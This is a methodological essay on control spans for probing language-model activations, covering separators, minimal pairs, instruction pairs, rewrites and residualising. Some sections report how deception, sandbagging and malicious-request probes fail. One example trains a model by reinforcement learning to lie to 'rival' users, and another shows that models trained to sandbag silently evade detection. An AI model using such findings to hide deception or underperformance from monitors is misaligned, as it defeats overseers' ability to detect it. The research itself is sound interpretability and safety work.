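Same-document separators are mainly useful for exposing a signal that belongs to the whole document. Suppose a researcher trains a hedging probe on hedged sentences from inspection reports and plain sentences from recipes. On new documents, the ends of hedged sentences score 4.1 on average and the ends of recipe sentences score 0.3. But the ends of the unhedged sentences in the same reports average 4.0. The probe barely distinguishes a hedged sentence from a plain one such as "The crew left at noon," so it has most likely learned to recognise inspection reports.

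The same check would probably have revealed the problem with Sahoo and colleagues' reasoning probe, because other sentence ends in the same task format should have scored about as high as the reasoning itself.

However, high separator scores have other possible causes, which the researcher should check before abandoning the claim. One is leakage from the target, which the researcher can test for by scoring the separators before and after the target separately. In a model that reads from left to right, a full stop before the target can't contain information from the target's words. Leakage is therefore the better explanation if only the later separators score high, whereas information about the document as a whole is the better explanation if the earlier ones do too.

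Some controls may also have the property being studied. Jung and colleagues took 138 passages that their language model had not marked as events and asked three people whether each was a main event. They had already sorted these passages into easy ones, such as description, and hard ones, such as minor actions. At least two of the three people accepted 4.9% of the easy passages, 28.6% of the hard ones, and 91.9% of the passages the model had marked. Researchers therefore cannot assume that unmarked text lacks the property, especially if the property has vague boundaries, as hedging does. They can read a sample of the controls to estimate how many have it.

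The property may also extend over the whole document. For example, a cautious engineer may write a cautious report, and the model may represent that caution at every full stop. The result would then be genuine, but the claim would have to be about documents rather than sentences.

Low separator scores are harder to interpret than high ones. They make a purely document-wide signal unlikely, but one would also expect them from a probe that detects the word "probably", sentences about safety, or almost anything else that varies from sentence to sentence.

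### Why separators are not neutral

Some of a model's internal features seem to respond specifically to separators, which is evidence against treating a full stop as a position where the model represents very little. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) examined sparse-autoencoder features from SmolLM2, a small open model. They found one feature that is active on full stops and ellipses at sentence ends, another that is active on a wider range of sentence boundaries, and others for list markers. A language model wrote the feature descriptions from only 16 contexts each, so they are better treated as leads than as findings. Still, they suggest that a probe trained on mid-sentence targets and sentence-final controls would have an easy shortcut.

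He and colleagues measured how Qwen3-4B's surprisal and activations changed around sentence boundaries in English stories. Surprisal, which is higher for words the model gives lower probability, rose towards the boundary and peaked immediately after it, as did the change in activation from one word to the next. A measure of local complexity, the number of dimensions that nearby activations effectively occupy, peaked one word earlier, on the last word of the sentence. These results come from one model and one kind of text, but they suggest that it matters to map characters to tokens accurately. With an error of a single token, a study can end up comparing the end of one sentence with the start of another, where activations differ whatever the sentences are about.

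Punctuation also changes how much of the earlier text affects the model's next prediction. In *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B on English and Chinese articles.

1. Give the model 100 words and record its probabilities for the next word.
2. Keep the last few words, and delete the rest, shuffle them or replace them with random words.
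3. Record the probabilities again and measure how far they have moved.
4. Repeat with between 1 and 20 words kept intact.

The predictions changed less as the stretch of intact text grew, and the size of the change dropped sharply once that stretch extended back past the start of the current sentence. Keeping more words intact beyond that point made little difference. The models were therefore predicting mostly from the current sentence. A copy of GPT-2 with random weights did not show this pattern.

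Liu and Ding then removed the last punctuation mark, and the effect of the boundary nearly disappeared. When they kept the punctuation but replaced the nouns and verbs with others that made the sentences meaningless, the effect weakened but remained. The effect therefore seems to depend mostly on the mark itself. Commas had less consistent effects. A comma followed by a conjunction such as "and" produced a clear effect in Chinese, but in English the effect was weak in Qwen2.5 and absent in GPT-2.

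Two separators at the same distance from a target may therefore not be equally exposed to it, because one may have a full stop in between and the other only a comma. Deleting punctuation to tidy up a control also changes how the model uses the surrounding text. But Liu and Ding measured predictions, not activations, so a probe might still find traces of the target several sentences later.

Adding delimiters can also have large effects. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained probes to decide whether two words rhyme, a task where chance accuracy is 50%. Putting slashes between the letters, so that "boy" became "b/o/y", raised accuracy from 66.2% to 79.1% at 60% of GPT-2's depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy from 79.8% to 85.1% at 20% of the depth but lowered it from 72.5% to 56.3% at the embedding layer, before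 the model has combined any tokens.

The gains probably come mainly from the way the slash forces the tokenizer to split the word into letters, which gives the later layers more detailed material to work with. The fall at the embedding layer fits this explanation, since the probe reads only the last token, and a single letter contains less information than a whole word or a large part of one. These slashes are inside words, so the study provides little evidence about full stops between sentences. It does show that inserting a delimiter to create a convenient boundary may change the tokens around it and therefore what a probe can read.

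Activations at separators may even reflect text that comes after them. Jung and colleagues saved activations at the ends of events while models wrote stories, and trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next: a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world. They scored the probes by average precision, which is high when the true cases rank near the top. In all four models, the probes beat a baseline based only on how common each kind of event was, by 0.19 to 0.28. They also beat two predictors built from embeddings of the preceding text when predicting the next event, but not reliably when predicting later ones.

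This complicates the comparison of separators before and after the target. At the full stop after "noon", the model has not yet read the word "probably", but its activations may already contain signs that a hedge is coming. The risk is greatest when the model is writing the text, as in Jung and colleagues' study. It remains when someone else wrote the text, because a cautious sentence is more likely after a report has described a cracked beam.

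### The rhyme at the newline

Ma and Rui provide the clearest evidence that an activation at a separator can contain information the model doesn't use there. They gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a newline, and let them write the second line, which has to end with a rhyming word like "night". They asked whether the activation at the newline, where the model starts writing, already contains the rhyme, and whether the model uses it from there.

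For the first question they trained linear probes to predict the final word of the second line, on 1,000 couplets with 200 held out. This word came eight tokens after the newline on average. Probes at the newline and at the last word of the first line did much better than probes at the tokens between the newline and the rhyme. In ordinary text from the Pile, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies.

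The advantage of the newline over the first generated token grew with model size. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it was indistinguishable from zero, but it was clear in the largest model of each family.

Probing alone can't answer the second question, so Ma and Rui used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another.

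1. Run the model on a line that ends in "fear" and save its activations at the newline.
2. Run it on the same line ending in "fright", and put the saved activations in place of its own at the newline.
3. Let the model write the second line, and check whether it rhymes with "fear".
4. Repeat with the activations at the last word instead of the newline.

They did this for five pairs of lines, with 20 completions each, in 14 models. The table shows how often the completion used the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer at once.

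| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In 13 of the 14 models, including those not in the table, replacing the newline changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. In the larger models, the rhyme depended on the last word, even though a probe could read the coming rhyme from the newline. Only Gemma-3-27B used the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in that model, the last word's effect fell sharply around layer 30, while the newline's effect peaked at 63% at layer 33. The comma between the two had almost no effect at any layer.

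They traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. At the newline, three of the five directed at least 95% of their attention to the last word. Patching only the route through these five heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about nine tenths of the peak effect.

Five pairs of lines is a small sample, and the results for Gemma-3-27B ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs at the peak layer. The contrast with the other models is too large for the small sample or this variation to explain. It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond rhyme, because rhyming makes it unusually useful for a model to retain information about one earlier word.

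Ma and Rui suggest that the other models' newlines may carry the rhyme only because they attend to the last word, with no later step using it. If so, a full stop after a hedge could similarly carry information about the hedge. The probe would then give the full stop a high score, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the signal belonged to the whole document. An intervention that has no effect at a separator doesn't rule this out, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

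### The case for separators and the case against

The obvious argument for separator controls is that they take little work. A report with 300 sentences and ten hedges offers up to 290 of them, while ten content-matched controls may require ten rewrites, each of which risks changing more than the hedge. Separators also leave the text unchanged, which is especially valuable for reasoning traces, because the model didn't write the edited version of a step. They also address the problem that has most often undermined probing studies, a difference in source or format between two sets of documents. A probe that can't distinguish its targets from other sentence ends in the same document has failed a very easy test, so this test is worth running before a harder one.

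All 290 controls come from one report, however, so they amount to far fewer than 290 independent observations. Jung and colleagues handle this kind of dependence by resampling whole stories when they calculate their margins of error. Under that approach, a study with 20 reports has a sample size of 20, regardless of how many full stops the reports contain.

The more serious objection is that passing the test proves little. Separators control for properties of the document but for almost nothing about the sentence, and most rival explanations for a claim about hedging concern the sentence. If every hedge in the report were the word "probably", a program that searched for that word would reach an AUROC of 1 without using the model.

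## Controls matched on content

Content-matched controls address explanations based on the sentence itself, which separators leave open. Researchers build these controls in four main ways, and the table shows how each would apply to the hedging study.

| Construction | Target | Control | Holds fixed | Lets vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | "The bridge is probably safe." | "The bridge is certainly safe." | Subject, grammar, length | One word and everything that comes with it |
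| Role swap | "The bridge is probably safe and the road is certainly closed." | "The bridge is certainly safe and the road is probably closed." | Every word, length | Word order |
| Rewrite | A cautious paragraph from the report | The same findings, stated flatly | Subject, facts, rough length | Wording, the rewriter's style |
| Same text, different instruction | "The bridge is safe." after "Answer as someone who is unsure." | "The bridge is safe." after "Answer as someone who is certain." | Every token of the span | The instruction and whatever it changes in the model |

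### Minimal pairs

A probe can still separate minimal pairs by the few words that differ. Changing only words that reveal little by themselves can weaken this cue.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tests moral judgements with pairs of sentences that share the morally loaded verb, so the judgement depends on the rest of the sentence. An invented example is "He deceived the patient about the party" and "He deceived the patient about the dose". A baseline using only single words still scored 0.63, so the other words were somewhat informative on their own, but the paper reports that a probe could read the moral judgement from the context.

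The paper also lists three standard checks: testing on pairs whose key word (such as "betray") never appeared in training, testing on paraphrases, and swapping words to mislead the probe. It relies instead on the shared verb, which it presents as the stronger test. This seems too generous, because a shared verb rules out only the verb itself as a cue. A probe could still learn that "deceived" together with "dose" is bad, and only new words or paraphrases would expose this.

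Another safeguard is to vary the wording across pairs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) studies constructions in which a word like "who" depends on a gap later in the sentence, using templates filled with many different words. Because several words can fill the role of "who", a mechanism that responds to only one of them won't account for all the pairs. The study also includes sentences that link a capital city to its country, with about the same distance between the two related words. If a mechanism responds just as strongly to these sentences, it probably has more to do with distance, or with linking words in general, than with syntax.

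### Role swaps

A role swap keeps all the words but changes who does what. *What BERT is not* (2019) used sentences from an experiment on people, such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served". Swapping "customer" and "waitress" gives a sentence that describes a much less likely event but has the same words and length, so counting words can't separate the two.

*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) measured how much more surprising a verb became to language models when the nouns in the sentence swapped places, and when a different noun replaced one of them. Replacements had a larger effect than swaps, and the smallest GPT-2 model showed no sensitivity to swaps. The paper attributes the difference to the new word cues that replacements introduce. A minimal pair that replaces a word may therefore make a model look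 more sensitive to roles than it is.

Swapping the roles in a sentence can also change how plausible it is. "The waitress served the customer" describes a common event, while "the customer served the waitress" describes an unusual one. A probe that separates the two may be detecting the unusual event rather than the roles. Pairs whose two versions are closer in plausibility, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", would reduce this problem.

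A classifier can also use sentence structure to get the right answer. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether two sentences assign the same roles, and warns that simple tricks can solve such a task. If every pair with the same roles combined an active sentence with a passive one, and every pair with opposite roles combined two active sentences, the classifier would only have to detect the change in structure. The study used three structural contrasts, including active versus passive, and its comparison of similarities separated pairs by how many of the three they differed in.

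In a left-to-right model, a swap holds the words fixed only after the model has processed all of them. At "safe" in the table's example, the preceding words are "The bridge is probably" in one sentence and "The bridge is certainly" in the other, so at that point the pair is no better than a minimal pair. By the final full stop, the model has processed the same words in both sentences. The researcher should take the activation there and test whether it encodes which of the two claims is hedged.

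### The same text after different instructions

A control span can have the same wording as the target span and differ only in the text that precedes it. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) trained a deception probe on 306 pairs of this kind. In one pair, both versions state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but one follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and the other follows an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the statement's tokens are identical, any difference between their activations must come from the instruction.

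But the statement is true in both versions, and a researcher wrote it in advance. The label therefore records which instruction came first, and nobody has lied. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how well such labels match actual lying when the model does write its own answers in a setting that tempts it to lie:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction].

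If a model lies 10% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, the labels match its behaviour 75% of the time. Jayabahu also inserted responses that gave no answer, so that neither version could contain a lie, and probes still separated the two instructions. A high AUROC on instruction pairs is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lies.

The wording of the instruction also affects the result. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used 34 instruction pairs that express the contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways, for example as an identity or as a role. It also used 23 pairs based on a list of deception types, seven of which describe behaviour that isn't deceptive. According to Jayabahu, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC in this study. A researcher who used only one pair would have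 little idea how much the result depended on its wording.

The opposite construction keeps the instruction fixed and changes the response. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a training set in which the same system prompt and user message are followed by two responses, one that repeats the information in the system prompt and one that contradicts it. A probe could then predict the label from the words of the response, but not from the prompt. Training a probe on one construction and testing it on the other would show whether it depends on either cue.

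An instruction can also follow the text, but in a left-to-right model it can't alter activations at the text, so the researcher takes the activation at the end of the instruction. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended instructions of controlled length to chat messages and measured how well a probe ranked malicious messages from datasets it had not trained on. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points. Asking it to classify the message as "A" or "B", with no meaning attached to either letter, raised it by 3.6 points. Appending an unrelated fact about the ocean made almost no difference.

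Without the "A" or "B" version, readers would naturally have credited the gain to the mention of malice. The ocean fact was also a useful control. It raised the AUROC by 1.3 points on Gemma-4-12B, so part of the gain there came from appending any text.

### Two labels that always agree

Jayabahu's main experiment shows what can go wrong when the controls never separate the property being studied from a closely correlated one. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value.

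| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the secret bit always equals the prescribed answer. A "truth probe" trained only on allies therefore receives the same labels as a probe for the prescribed answer, and its training data cannot determine which of the two it reads. With rivals, the labels are opposites, so the same scores give an AUROC for truth and an AUROC for the prescribed answer that add up to 1.

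Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. In the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, and so 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model had not hidden or discarded the truth, as a researcher who saw only the 0.006 might conclude.

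The ally and rival prompts differ in one word, so they form a minimal pair. This control resolves the ambiguity only if both prompts are in the training data with their true labels. The comparison is partly confounded by dataset size, since the mixed set had about 700 examples and the ally set about half as many, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. More data alone seems unlikely to explain the change from 0.006 to 1.000, because extra ally trials would leave the ambiguity in place, but how much it contributed is unknown.

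The probe doesn't always follow the prescribed answer. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the ally-trained probes for those models scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In another test, two probes for the same Llama model both had perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. More validation on ally trials would not have revealed this difference.

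Since the system prompt states the bit, the successful probe may be detecting a retained copy of it. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. On a Gemma-2-9B model prompted to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. This is some evidence against direct copying, although this model deceived rivals much less reliably than the one in the main experiment.

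### Paired worlds

Sometimes the labels differ, but one still determines the other. Sion (2026) encountered this in *Before the Choice* while studying whether a model represents the option it rejects. Gemma-4-31B read a description of a small network of states and chose between two actions, each leading down a different path. Sion asked whether the activation just before the answer represented a particular state on the rejected path.

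The original task had only two possible states at the relevant step, one on each path, so a probe that identified the chosen state could find the other by elimination. On development data, a control that used elimination identified the unchosen state in both members of a matched pair 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the probe that identified it directly. High accuracy on that task was therefore not evidence that the model represented the unchosen path.

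Sion redesigned the task so that elimination would fail.

1. Give the rejected path two possible continuations of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end.
2. Make a second world in which the two continuations change places. The best action, the text of the chosen path, the set of state names and the number of times each name appears all stay the same.
3. Put the changed lines after the points in the prompt where the candidate states' activations are taken.
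4. Give the probe those activations and the one just before the answer, and ask it which state leads to the reward.

Step 3 makes the candidates' activations bit-for-bit identical in the two worlds, which Sion checked in 1,000 pairs. A probe that uses only these activations and the chosen action therefore gets the same input and gives the same answer in both worlds. That answer can be right in only one of them, so the probe's accuracy can't exceed 50%. Higher accuracy requires information from the activation just before the answer.

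The probe reached 52.1%, which was not significantly above chance (p = 0.18). It could pick out a state on the chosen path from 12 candidates with 88.6% accuracy and identify the chosen path's continuation with 75.6%, so it was not generally insensitive. When the changed lines came before the candidates, so that the candidates' activations could differ too, accuracy on the rejected path rose to 70.3%. These results were exploratory. Sion estimated that a follow-up with about 600 groups of worlds would have a 35% chance of detecting an advantage as small as two points, and did not run it.

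A positive result would also have had limits, because the two prompts still differ in their rules and the model could encode that difference without simulating the rejected path. The design excludes one specific shortcut with unusual certainty.

Scoring matched pairs jointly can produce false positives. Sion first planned to count a pair as correct only if the probe was right in both worlds, with 25% as chance. But a probe that tends to give opposite answers in the two worlds would be right in both half the time, even with no information about which state was correct. In simulations of this case, the original rule gave a positive result every time. Sion replaced it with accuracy per world, compared with 50%, and treated each group of related worlds as one unit in the significance test. Any study that scores matched pairs jointly should check for the same problem.

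### Rewriting harmful requests

Short templates allow exact matching, but researchers studying natural text usually have to rewrite whole sentences. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* for probes that detect malicious requests. Developers could use such probes to stop a request before the model answers it.

1. Train a classifier on the last token's activation in the final layer to separate malicious requests from benign ones, such as those in Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.
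2. Test it on held-out requests from the same datasets.
3. Have GPT-4o "clean" the malicious requests by replacing the harmful words with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread".
4. Have GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned requests, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the phrasing.

In step 2, probe accuracy was above 98% for every combination of model and dataset, but two results already gave reason for doubt. A simple classifier using single words and adjacent word pairs scored between 84% and 100%. When Wang and colleagues tested probes on malicious requests from datasets outside the training data, accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%, so the probes classified most of these requests as benign.

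The table gives the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the benign set. Cleaned and paraphrased requests are harmless, so the correct answer for them is "benign".

| Model | Malicious dataset | Original (%) | Cleaned (%) | Cleaned and paraphrased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
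| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

Across all the combinations of models and datasets tested, accuracy on cleaned requests was between 8% and 37%. The probes classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious, so the low accuracy doesn't mean that they lost their signal.

Cleaning replaces harmful content with harmless content but keeps the phrasing, and the probes still labelled most of the cleaned requests "malicious". Paraphrasing the cleaned requests, which changed only their phrasing, switched most of the labels to "benign". This suggests that the probes relied largely on the phrasing of requests in the malicious datasets. They also relied on particular words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python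 process.

The study includes no paraphrases of the original harmful requests. If the probes classified such paraphrases as benign, phrasing would explain nearly all of the probes' behavior, but if they still classified them as malicious, content would matter as well. A full design would cross content with phrasing, much as *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* crosses context with format. The results on unfamiliar datasets partly make up for the missing paraphrases, since the probes classified most harmful requests with different phrasing as benign.

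GPT-4o's style may also explain the recovery. An OpenAI model generated most of Alpaca, so the paraphrases may have resembled the benign training set for reasons unrelated to the removed phrasing. The cleaned requests may also be unusual text, because the instructions asked GPT-4o for harmless words that sound or look like the harmful ones, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A probe trained on two fairly narrow datasets could produce almost any output on text like that.

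These results don't show that the models fail to represent harm. Asked directly by Wang and colleagues whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. But those requests came from the original datasets, where phrasing and harm still go together, so the models could have relied on phrasing too. Asking about the cleaned requests would have been more informative. The probes' training data contained no harmless requests phrased like malicious ones, so training did not penalize relying on phrasing. The obvious next step is to add cleaned requests to that data as controls.

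### Removing the textual evidence

Another kind of rewrite removes the words that reveal a behaviour but is meant to leave the behaviour in place. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studied probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

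The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, it was barely better than guessing, at 0.51 compared with 0.89.

Whether the filter removed a confound or the property itself depends on how the researcher defines the property. Sandbagging is a behaviour, so a model that could solve a problem and deliberately doesn't is sandbagging even if no text mentions it. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's answers under different conditions. A system prompt that orders the model to fail is therefore a cue that anyone could read without a probe, and filtering it out is fair. Hedging, however, consists of wording, so deleting "probably" and every similar expression would leave no hedged sentences to detect.

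A model's written reasoning can be evidence of bias and may also cause the biased decision. Suppose a model writes that an applicant is probably too old and then rejects her. If the researcher deletes that sentence from the model's input, the model might no longer reject her. If the researcher leaves it in the input but excludes its activations from the probe, later activations can still carry its content. A model trained to be biased without writing it down may reach the same decision in a different way, so a probe that fails on that model may still have correctly detected bias that a model states in writing.

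The result is still discouraging for anyone who wants a probe to detect what a model doesn't write down, since reading the text won't help there. The 0.51 is harder to interpret as evidence about representation, because the silent models may not represent sandbagging in a form a linear probe can read, or the extra training may have moved that representation to where the probe no longer detects it. Positive controls like Sion's would help distinguish these two explanations.

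*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall, from 1.0 to below 0.10, in the AUROC of probes for malicious intent after highly predictive words were removed. A score so far below 0.5 means that something still separated the two sets and the probe ranked them backwards, although the paper describes the fall as a collapse. The deletions themselves may have left a pattern that distinguished the sets. The paper's other test uses pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, which avoids this particular problem because nothing has to be deleted.

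### What rewriting costs

A language model's rewrite changes more than the researcher asks for. If GPT-4o writes all the controls and people wrote all the targets, a probe can succeed by recognising GPT-4o's style. The simplest precaution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the targets too, instructing it to keep the property being probed, so that both sets share its style. Researchers can measure how detectable that style is by training a surface classifier to tell originals from rewrites.

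In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, Hristov (2026) shortened models' earlier reasoning partway through a task and found that they usually reasoned more briefly afterwards. Rewording alone might have caused this, so Hristov added a control that paraphrased the earlier reasoning at 90% to 110% of its original word count. After paraphrasing, the later reasoning did not get systematically shorter, with a median change of +0.7% and a confidence interval from −8.2% to +9.7%.

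The models solved 68 of 69 tasks with the original reasoning but 59 with the paraphrases, so the paraphrases had lost something the models needed or made it harder to use. A model might reason for longer to compensate, which could have hidden any shortening caused by the new wording. Hristov therefore doesn't claim that the control isolates length.

A probing study could have the same problem without anyone noticing, because a set of hedged and unhedged sentences has no task success rate that would drop and reveal it. If the text comes from a task, running the task on the rewrites and reporting the result is worthwhile. Otherwise, someone has to check the rewrites by reading them. In Hristov's study, GPT 5.6 Sol both wrote the shortened versions and judged them, and the errors it caught included two rewrites that turned an estimate into a binding quote. Two people later compared six of the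 accepted rewrites with the originals. One passed all six. The other did not pass two of them, mostly because they were unsure whether the rewrites kept the model's next step the same.

Rejecting bad rewrites is likely to bias the sample toward passages that are easy to rewrite. Hristov's checks excluded 14 of 72 reasoning histories, nine of them because the rewrite was not faithful enough. In a hedging study, such a filter might keep sentences with a single removable "probably" and drop those that hedge in every clause.

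### Matched and random replacements

Content matching also applies to activation patching, where the replacement activation can come from a matched text. The replacement destroys the original activation, so a change in the output may come from that loss rather than from whatever distinguishes the two texts.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They measured the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. Early in training, Pythia-160M gives the repeated name the higher score, so the difference is negative.

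The matched replacement for the activation at the second "John" came from the same position in an otherwise identical sentence that had "Alice" there. The comparison replacement was a vector of random numbers, scaled to the same length as the original activation.

| Stage of training | No replacement | Matched replacement | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.167 |
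| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −0.336 |

The random vector had almost exactly the same effect as the matched activation. Both helped early in training and hurt at the end. The experiment therefore shows that the activation at the second "John" matters, and that its role reverses during training. It gives no reason to think that the information about "Alice" had any effect, though a reader could easily have assumed it did without the last column.

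Dahiya and Blondin then looked for the cause in particular attention heads. They replaced the heads' output with its average over many prompts in which neither name was repeated, because output from a single other prompt could insert a competing name. This moved the early model's preference towards the correct name by 0.804. To test whether the heads carry a name's identity, they changed only what the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name. The heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name, which a general disruption would not explain.

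Ma and Rui's rhyming experiment has the same advantage, since it counted only completions that rhymed with the new word. A random vector might well have destroyed the rhyme with "fright", but it would have been very unlikely to produce a rhyme with "fear".

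## Separating the target property from text type

A content-matched control can share its target's subject and most of its words and still be a different type of text. Text type (genre, format and source) becomes a confound when researchers take the targets from one dataset and the controls from another. For example, the hedging probe learned to recognise inspection reports because its plain sentences all came from recipes. Many probing studies use two datasets in this way because researchers who want examples of two behaviours often find a ready-made benchmark for each.

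### How easily a probe reads genre

This matters more because text type is easy to read from activations, at least when the genres are very different. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct respond to 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then split the responses into chunks and labelled each one as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code, and people removed the mislabelled chunks. The probes were a range of simple classifiers that took Mistral-7B's activations, averaged over each chunk, as input.

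The best probe had a macro F1 of 0.98 on held-out chunks. F1 combines the share of the probe's labels for a genre that are right with the share of that genre's members that it finds. Macro F1 averages this over the genres, so rare ones count as much as common ones. On CORE, a collection of web pages sorted into eight categories, the best score was 0.71. CORE's categories overlap more. For example, an opinion piece and a personal blog post can be almost the same text.

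Genre probes did worse on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues take this to mean that their probes rely on true representations of genre and not on spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because training also improves how a model represents vocabulary and topic, and code has a very different vocabulary from a story. Whether the probes detect genre itself or these other cues hardly matters for choosing control spans, because a probe for some other property can exploit any of them.

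### Three kinds of reasoning from three benchmarks

Sahoo and colleagues asked whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently. Deduction is applying a rule, induction is generalising from examples, and abduction is choosing the explanation that best fits some observations. They took 250 questions of each kind from three benchmarks.

| Reasoning | Benchmark | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
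|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0, logic problems with a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge, science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI, two observations to explain | 2 | 91.2% |

Each question's label was the benchmark it came from. The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Its accuracy was near chance in the early layers, probably because all the prompts end in the same words, and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. Sahoo and colleagues then ran four checks.

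1. They trained the same probe to predict the benchmark instead of the kind of reasoning. It also scored 100%, as it had to, because the two sets of labels are identical.
2. They trained a classifier on the number of answer options alone and report 33.3%, which is chance. This looks like a mistake. Two options always mean abduction, so a classifier that uses this and guesses between the other two kinds gets two thirds right.
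3. They dropped the abductive questions, so that every remaining question had four options. The probe was still nearly perfect, so it did not depend on the number of options alone.
4. They removed format features from the activations and trained the probe again. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%.

From the last check they conclude that format explains the entire separation. Whether that follows depends on how the removal works.

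### Subtracting what the confounds predict

Residualising, also known as confound regression, predicts each activation from the confounds and keeps only what the prediction misses. For an activation h and a list of confound values c,

ĥ = a + Bc

r = h − ĥ.

The researcher chooses the vector a and the matrix B that bring ĥ as close as possible to h across the training items, then gives the probe the residual r instead of h. Suppose length is the only confound and the first number in the activation rises by 0.1 for every extra token. Residualising then subtracts 2 more from that number for a 30-token span than for a 10-token one. The researcher should fit a and B on the training items alone, or information from the test items can affect what the probe learns. Neuroscientists use the same method. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, for example, subtracts eight possible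 confounds, including average brightness, from magnetic recordings of the brain before decoding them.

Sahoo and colleagues include three confounds in c: the benchmark's name, the number of options and the length of the model's response. The benchmark's name is equivalent to the reasoning label. When a confound only identifies an item's group, the best prediction of the item's activation is the group's mean, so residualising subtracts that mean from each item in the group. If one number in the activation averages 5 for deductive questions, 2 for inductive ones and −1 for abductive ones, all three averages become 0. A logistic regression trained on groups with equal means does best by setting all its weights to zero, which gives every item the same prediction.

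The probe would therefore have fallen to chance even if Qwen3-14B had a perfect representation of deduction. (Their version of the regression shrinks B slightly, which leaves small differences between the means, but this hardly affects the argument.) Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this, noting that including the source may remove genuine signal. They leave a milder version, which removes only option count and response length, to future work. Even removing response length is questionable, since one kind of reasoning may need longer answers than another. Their data support a narrower claim than their title: with one benchmark per kind of reasoning, 100% accuracy is evidence neither for nor against the model representing the kinds separately.

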